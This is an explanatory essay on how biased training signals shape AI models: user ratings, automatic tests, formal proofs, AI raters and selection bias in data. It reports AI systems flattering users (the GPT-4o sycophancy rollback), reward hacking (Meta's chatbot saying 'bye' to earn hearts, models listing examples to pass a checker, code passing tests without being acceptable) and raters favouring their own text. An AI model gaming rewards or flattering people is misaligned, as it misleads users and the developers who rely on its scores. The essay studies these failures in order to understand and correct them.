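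A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

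OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Its second account explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Giving thumbs ratings a larger share of the reward can make a flattering answer beat an honest one even if both answers' scores stay the same, as can changing the weights in an AI rater's rubric.

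OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well in standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the update. An A/B test that relies on users' approval can't reveal the faults of a reward based on the same approval, just as an audit based on cost could not have revealed the faults of the hospital program.

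OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

### How much do people reward agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They used an AI rater to grade how much each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human choices between answers. The rater's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's in about 92% of test cases.

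In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public ask questions and vote on the answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. That 8.6-point gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, which is when agreement does most harm. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims, by 2.3 points.

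The Chatbot Arena result is an unusually direct case of observer bias, since the person judging the answer may have made the wrong claim themselves. But the two collections also differed in their questions and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking users instead of annotators.

Sycophancy also has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In these models, most of the sycophancy came from pretraining and from the example answers that developers had chosen.

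So a company can't get rid of flattery just by ignoring users' ratings. But the models studied were fairly small and learned preferences from prepared pairs of answers rather than from live thumbs-up ratings in a popular product. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time among the chatbots it compared.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta published much more detailed results from its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to an answer in Meta AI. Only about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million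 prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts did increase, though the smaller increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Training on hearts made the replies more cheerful, with about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes included a goodbye in every turn.

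Meta's chatbot said "bye" more often because users often send a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Saying "bye" to earn hearts is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. In every million answers, the strongest version gained about 280 hearts and said "bye" in about 21,000 more answers.

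Hearts also come from an unusual selection of conversations. They were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who only wanted a train time contributes little to the signal. People rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

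The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This suggests that hearts reflect something lasting, but people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back, and people can keep using a product that does them little good.

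The other 999 answers in a thousand raise a further problem, because silence can mean almost anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe it with an equation much like the one for clicks:

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*

*Y* is 1 if the user reacts, for example by copying the answer. *Y*\* is 1 if they liked it, and *T* is 1 if they are in a situation where they would react to an answer they liked. Suppose people like 60% of factual answers and copy half of those, but like 80% of conversational answers and copy only one in fifty of those. Users will therefore copy 30% of the factual answers and 1.6% of the conversational ones. A model that treats not copying as dislike will learn that people dislike almost all conversational answers, even though they like 80% of them.

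Wang and colleagues propose using the data to estimate both how much users like something and how readily they react to it. Their method recovered preferences well in tests, but the researchers had created the missing reactions by hiding ratings from existing data sets. Real users may stay silent for reasons the method doesn't model.

### What users know that raters don't

Users still have information that no hired rater has. A programmer finds out whether the suggested code works in her own project, and a traveller finds out whether the museum was open. Han and colleagues note that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Users can also supply a lot of feedback. At Meta's rate, a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day would collect about 10,000 hearts a day, in every kind of conversation where people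 send them, without anyone having to write test questions.

Users' behavior also conveys more than a single click or rating can. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages in real conversations, by comparing its original answer with what it would have written if it had known the user's response. This improved the model's scores on standard tests without harming its other abilities. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Adding these records to a model that predicted the workers' preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Such signals require no deliberate rating, though a long look can mean interest or confusion.

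The strongest evidence in favor of user feedback comes from written corrections, which identify the fault instead of only showing that the user was unhappy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when shown the complaint, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

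The researchers had first set aside about half of the complaints because these reflected one person's needs, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. This filter requires judging which wishes everyone shares. An AI model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's. A second experiment provides firmer evidence. The researchers planted errors in good answers, and the AI model's verdicts agreed well with a person's. Simulated feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

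Don-Yehiya and colleagues then picked out the real conversations in which only the version written with the user's complaint had fixed the problem. They showed an AI rater both versions but not the complaint. It preferred the corrected version in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who used that rater to decide whether users' complaints were worth collecting could have concluded that they weren't.

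## Language models trained on automatic tests and AI raters

For some tasks, a program can check an answer, so developers don't need opinions of it from users or hired raters. Developers use this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, mainly for mathematics and code. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), states that the method "eliminates the subjectivity" of human preferences. It removes the rater's opinion of each answer, but people still choose the problems, write many of the tests and decide what counts as a pass. These choices matter much more for software than for formal proofs.

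### How a pass or fail trains a model

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the procedure. A program picks a question, and the model writes several answers to it. A checker, or *verifier*, gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The program then adjusts the model to make passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely, and picks another question.

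A common version compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing answers are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below it. Training pushes the model strongly towards the two and weakly away from the six. If all eight fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, such rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but passes can be rare.

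The checker can be very simple. To train its R1-Zero model on mathematics, the company DeepSeek had the model write its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the model also received an equally weighted reward for setting out its reasoning in a required format. If each reward is worth one point, a wrong answer that follows the format gets one point, the same as a correct answer that doesn't.

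Checking only the final answer also leaves out how the model got there. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns the same reward as a model that divides properly.

### Formal proof as a training signal

A formal proof avoids this problem because a computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. But in 2026, AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

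Google DeepMind used Lean's proof checks to train AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples of learning from experience. Few problems existed in Lean, so Hubert, Mehta and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Mistranslations didn't spoil the training signal, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

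Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a good example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version allows the numbers to be 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It would be correct to reward a system for disproving this version, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

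AlphaProof's reward also includes a preference about style. The system loses one point for each step, so a 10-step proof scores −10. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts, so parts of five and eight steps score −8 instead of −13. These rules can't make an invalid proof pass, but they affect which valid proofs the system learns to find. Mathematicians might sometimes prefer a longer proof that explains more.

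### What people still check in a formal proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

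By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and a checker written separately in another programming language accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. In response, Breitner built a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The communities ran it and one other such checker on the Riemann proof. This level of scrutiny, which few sensors have had, makes instrument bias very unlikely.

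People still had to make sure that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which turns one complex number into another. Mathlib's version states that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that without the first exception, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

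Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), had constructed ζ in a way that happens to give it a value of about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis had no exception for 1, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. If the value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the real hypothesis is true. The value isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference. But people found the risk by reading the statement, and a proof checker couldn't have found it because it can't compare a statement with what mathematicians mean by it.

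This is little reading for a proof of 17 million lines, and experts in Lean and number theory had done it carefully. Other statements require far more. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state it. AI has also produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, the kind of indirect support Cronbach and Meehl looked for in psychological tests.

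People can also misread what a check covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who took "checked in Lean" to mean "main result proved" would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

### When the tests pass but the code isn't acceptable

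Software tests leave much more to judgment. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with what a programmer expected. It may miss errors on other inputs, and it rarely measures whether people can read and maintain the code.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and found none ready to add to the projects. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation and one had a fault in its main function.

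Staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix code that had passed the tests, whereas people had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the original work. Passing the tests was therefore evidence of real progress. But the sample was tiny, both projects had unusually strict standards, and METR's reviewers knew that an AI had written the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger study that fixed some of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests. Four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) without being told who or what wrote them. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

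The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the highest approval rate a model could be expected to reach, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't fix the problem.

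Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human work that their own projects had accepted. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, but their judgments still look very noisy. The tests would produce the same result every time, but they wouldn't measure whether the code was hard to read.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work. All five models are now out of date. Newer ones may write tidier code, but a reward based only on these tests would not encourage it.

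### When correct code fails the tests

Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark).

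In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so code that solved the problem under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out. For example, one programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models mentioned only one.

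These faults come from how people made the tests. Programmers had written them to check their own solutions, so the tests required everyone else's solutions to match the programmers' incidental choices. The faults remained even though three experts had screened every problem before OpenAI published the collection in 2024.

METR found tests rejecting valid patches much less often than OpenAI did. When maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one problem in 27. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model often failed, while METR checked a small sample from three projects.

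Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning included an option that the project added in a later version, and the tests required that option. The model's training data had apparently included the project's release notes. If developers used such tests as a reward, a model could score higher by remembering what the original programmer did than by writing correct code.

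### How training widens a small gap

A test that occasionally passes bad code may be good enough for measuring a model, but it is riskier as a reward. Training makes whatever passes more common, including the bad code, so reward hacking that starts as a rare accident can become frequent.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a case that Helff and colleagues found in 2026, in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. Suppose a model sees 2, 6 and 10 labelled "yes" and 3, 7 and 9 labelled "no". A good answer is that even numbers are "yes". Models trained with verifiable rewards often just listed each example with its label, which gives no way to label a new case, such as the number 14. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether an answer gave the right labels for the examples.

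A trick like this can spread because it works on many problems, including those the model can't solve. In this invented example, a model practises on 40 easy problems and 60 hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems: correct answers | 90% | 70% |
| Easy problems: wrong answers that pass | 1% | 28% |
| Hard problems: correct answers | 0% | 0% |
| Hard problems: wrong answers that pass | 2% | 80% |
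| All problems: answers that pass | 37.6% | 87.2% |
| All problems: correct answers | 36.0% | 28.0% |

On the hard problems, only the trick earns a reward, so training strengthens it there. The model then starts using the trick on easy problems that it used to solve honestly. The pass rate overstates the model's ability by 1.6 percentage points at the start and by 59 points at the end, although the checker hasn't changed.

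Moya and colleagues work out when this happens. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass, and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *q*), assuming that every correct answer passes. While the pass rate is rising, correctness falls whenever

*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*)

The left side is the correctness lost as passing answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. Two things affect *q*. Wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. Changes that help the model give correct answers may also make the trick more or less likely. If they make it less likely by enough, *q* falls, so reward hacking doesn't always grow. In an experiment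 with a language model, though, the reward rose while correctness fell.

They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the questions, answers and passes it contains would look the same whether the passing answers were right or wrong. Detecting it requires separate evidence of which answers are correct. When the researchers added such evidence for some of the accepted answers, wrong answers became less common and correct ones more common.

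Formal proof is safer because almost any proof that passes the checker is valid, which leaves training little error to amplify. Some people worried that AI systems would exploit bugs in Lean's checkers instead of writing real proofs, but Breitner had not seen any try this without being asked to.

### AI raters and written principles

No program can check whether a letter is kind. For requests that depend on such judgments, developers can train a model on users' approval, which can reward flattery, or use an AI rater.

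In 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced an influential way of training with AI raters. The researchers wrote a short list of principles in ordinary language, such as choosing the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model picked which of two answers better fitted one of the principles. The researchers used many such choices to train a *preference model*, whose scores for new answers became part of the reward. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

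The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared it with training on human preferences for summarising text. People preferred each method's summaries to those of a model trained with neither about 70% of the time. On that task, replacing the human raters led to little or no loss of quality, as people judged it.

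Outsiders can criticize a list of principles, as they can a written definition of text quality. But the AI rater has to interpret a principle such as "be less harmful", and it learned how to do that from human writing and often from earlier human ratings. People's habits can therefore still affect its choices in ways that the list doesn't show.

An AI rater is also easier to exploit than a fixed rule. DeepSeek avoided learned raters when it trained R1-Zero to reason, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

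### Order, length and a rater's own answers

Researchers can test an AI rater for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether its verdict changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The models they tested are long out of date, so the percentages they reported are only of historical interest, but the tests are still useful.

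The first test reversed the order of two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, and an early version of Claude did so for only 24%. Both answers in each pair came from the same model and were often similar in quality, so these figures are lower than they would be for clearly different answers. Developers can largely cancel this order bias by asking once in each order and counting only the verdicts that agree.

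The next test padded 23 answers by repeating their points in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time. Length is harder to correct for than order, because a longer answer is sometimes better. If a developer deducts points for every extra word, a model may learn to leave out a necessary warning.

AI raters may also favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-4 and Claude but didn't have enough data to be sure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise their own text, and that models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more. A developer can use a different company's model as the rater, but the two models may favour similar answers if they learned from similar text.

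People are not necessarily better raters. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. People and AI raters can also agree because they make the same errors. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), experts, crowd workers and language models rated the same answers, some with deliberate faults. Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A developer who checked an AI rater only against human ratings could therefore miss a bias towards fluent but false answers.

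### AI and human reviewers on the same tasks

OpenAI's more recent *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer collection of software problems. OpenAI had recommended the collection but withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each one. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every suspicious task.

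The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the collection, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. There is no reference standard for a broken task, so the engineers may have been too strict or the AI-assisted review too lenient. Either way, the two gave similar results for the collection as a whole. OpenAI argues that AI agents now make it practical to find faults that used to cost too much to look for.

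The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most over tests that checked too little of what a task required, so that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. Developers who use AI to screen tests before training on them may therefore miss the tests that reward hacking depends on. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so neither could catch a fault in the other 445.

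## Whether hidden bias can be found and corrected

When OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted review disagreed about which coding tasks were broken, nobody had a better measurement to show which was right. Repeating both reviews would have reduced their noise but not shown which was biased. To find a bias, researchers need information that doesn't come from the biased record.

### What more records can't fix

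A record can be written as the sum of three parts:

*r* = *t* + *b* + *e*

Here *t* is the true value, *b* is the systematic error for that person's group, and *e* is noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* records is wrong by *b* plus a random error of about *σ*/√*n*. Suppose a sensor reads 1.5 points too high for one group and *σ* is 2 points. The random error is about 1 point after four readings and 0.02 points after 10,000, but the systematic error is still 1.5 points. This biases a comparison of group averages only if *b* differs between groups, because equal errors cancel.

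Many training labels are a yes or a no, so the errors are missed cases and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for what gets recorded:

recorded rate = *θq* + (1 − *θ*)*a*

*θ* is the true rate, *q* is the share of real cases that the sensor catches, and *a* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Suppose a hospital screens two groups for a disease with a sensor that never gives a false alarm, so *a* is zero. Here are two possible worlds:

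| | First group: true rate | Cases caught | Recorded | Second group: true rate | Cases caught | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one | 20% | 90% | 18% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| World two | 20% | 90% | 18% | 30% | 60% | 18% |

The hospital would record 18% of each group as ill in both worlds, however many people it screened. A model trained on these records would give both groups the same risk, and it would look accurate when tested on more of the same records. But in world two, the sensor would miss illness in 12% of the second group, compared with 2% of the first.

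Doctors can tell world one from world two with a fairly small check. Suppose they pick 500 members of the second group at random and test them using a reference standard. They will find the disease in about 30% of them in world two, plus or minus 4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/500)), compared with about 20% in world one, plus or minus 3.5.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in AI raters that favour elaborate answers, in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Developers often try to estimate this preference from the rater's choices and subtract it. But if a rater treats a plain answer and an elaborate one as equally good, they may really be equal, or the plain one may be two points better, with the rater adding two points to the other for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same choices. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every possible size of bias fitted the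 data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

The usual correction produces a number by assuming that better answers are no more elaborate than worse ones. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true, and the correction helped five cheap AI raters find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. In two existing collections, the correction did harm because it subtracted real quality along with the bias.

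Developers can test whether wording biases a rater by showing it a plain and an elaborate version of each answer. The content is the same, so any difference in verdicts must come from the wording. This works because developers can change the wording without changing the content. A hospital checking a measurement for skin-colour bias can't measure the same patient with two skin colours, so it needs a reference standard instead.

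### Why millions of responses can be worth 400

The 500 people in the check have to be a random sample, which automatic records seldom are. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity for how far the average of any sample is from the average of the whole population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

*f* is the share of the population that gets recorded, and *σ* is how much the quantity varies from person to person. *ρ*, the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero. *ρ* moves away from zero when, for example, sick people are more likely than healthy ones to have a blood test.

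Meng estimated *ρ* at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. He then considered a far larger survey with the same *ρ*, in which 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, respond. If Trump's true support is 50%, the survey's estimate would be off by 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400. Treating the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 points.

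A small difference in response rates can produce a defect of this size. If half of voters support Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of other voters respond, his share of the responses will be 47.5%. Nobody reading the responses would notice anything odd.

The identity also shows that a data set's reliability depends on the share of the population it records, and that the number of records alone is a poor guide. If 80% of the population were in the data and *ρ* were still −0.005, the error would be only about 0.1 points. A payroll system that covers nearly every worker can therefore be excellent for measuring wages, while a log covering 1% of a large population may be less useful than a small survey.

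Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because the sample has no information about the people left out. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true vote. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, did this for a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans and found a *ρ* of −0.0030 for Trump after adjusting for turnout, close to the 2016 figure. Before the survey's final weighting, its state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as 12 to 22 random responses. Correcting the 2024 figures with the defect from 2016 reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. A known defect can therefore help correct later data if the way people get into the data stays about the same.

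*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared survey estimates of Covid-19 vaccination with official counts. In May 2021, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses overestimated it by 14 points.

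A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that Meng's approach covers only one kind of survey error, a skewed sample. Meng himself says the identity applies only when the recorded values can be trusted, so it describes selection bias. A city could put microphones on every street, raising the sampled fraction *f* to 1, and still count fireworks as gunfire.

### When more labels widen the gap

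Collecting more data can make things worse when the labels are biased. Li and colleagues tested this with methods that choose which examples to label next, including some designed to treat groups more equally. One experiment used the census extract in which far more men than women earn over $50,000. The researchers invented a fairer set of labels by changing some women's labels until both sexes had the same rate of positives. They then trained models on the original labels, starting with 10 and adding more up to a limit of 200.

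As one of the fairness methods collected more data, the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the original labels but grew when measured against the invented construct. The model was less accurate for men by the original labels and less accurate for women by the construct, so a developer who used the original labels to decide which group needed more attention would have helped the wrong one.

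Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each post, they used the label from whichever labeller was most biased against African American English. As the model learned from more of these labels, the gap in accuracy between dialects seemed to close, but checking the model against more careful labels showed that the gap had widened.

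These experiments show what can happen but not how often it does. The researchers simulated the construct in one and picked the worst labellers in the other, and the "careful" labels were majority votes by crowd workers. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) offer broader support in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In seven data sets, they either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Leaving people out did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while wrong labels could do much more, especially when other details in the data revealed who belonged to the group.

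So a developer who finds a model performing badly for some group shouldn't just collect more records of the same kind from that group. Representation still matters, because leaving people out when calibrating a device can bias the labels it later produces, as happened with the oximeters.

### Correcting a record with a small checked sample

A check sample can do more than reveal a bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few trusted measurements with a large number of automatic ones. For an average, the formula is

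corrected average = average of all automatic records − average of (automatic record − truth) in the checked sample

Suppose the hospital in world two has 100,000 automatic records for the second group, and the sensor finds the disease in 18% of them. Among the 500 people checked, the sensor finds it in 90 (18%) and the reference standard finds it in 150 (30%), so the sensor's rate is 12 points too low. Adding 12 points to the 18% from the automatic records gives a corrected rate of 30%. The checked sample alone gives the same rate, but including the automatic records reduces the margin of error from 4.0 points to 2.9. Doctors would have to test nearly twice as many people to get that improvement from checks alone.

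The method doesn't require the automatic records to be accurate, but bad ones can make the result less precise. If the sensor were no more accurate than a coin toss, the margin of error would grow to 5.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) adapts to the quality of the records, so poor ones do little harm.

Two demanding requirements remain. The people checked must represent the population of interest, which rules out blood tests that doctors ordered because they were worried. The reference standard must also measure the intended concept, such as illness. A hospital that checks its billing data against more careful billing data can correct typing errors but learns nothing about untreated illness.

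People also tend to check only the records a model flagged, so they don't see the ones it missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, then compared pay. The usual test is to read some of the advertisements flagged as remote and count how many really are. The model would have passed easily, because it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the jobs that weren't remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones.

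The remote jobs that the model missed also paid about 8% more than similar ones it identified. The model identified short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once. Long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs, when the corrected figure was about 15%. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and none of the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the corrected figure.

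To find remote jobs the model missed, someone has to read advertisements it did not flag. Most of these aren't remote, so the work is slow, and a single advertisement read can represent 300. Farahat therefore focused on the kinds of job where the model was most likely to have missed some.

The readers can reintroduce observer bias. When a person could see the salary in the advertisements, their judgments of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, but hiding the salary takes little effort. Farahat also found that 86% of the model's apparent false alarms were correct, because the advertisement did describe a remote job and the employer had filled in the form wrongly. Using the form as the reference standard would have attributed the employers' mistakes to the model.

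### Using several imperfect measures

Many constructs have no reference standard, or have one that costs too much. Researchers can sometimes use several imperfect measures instead, if the measures' errors have unrelated causes.

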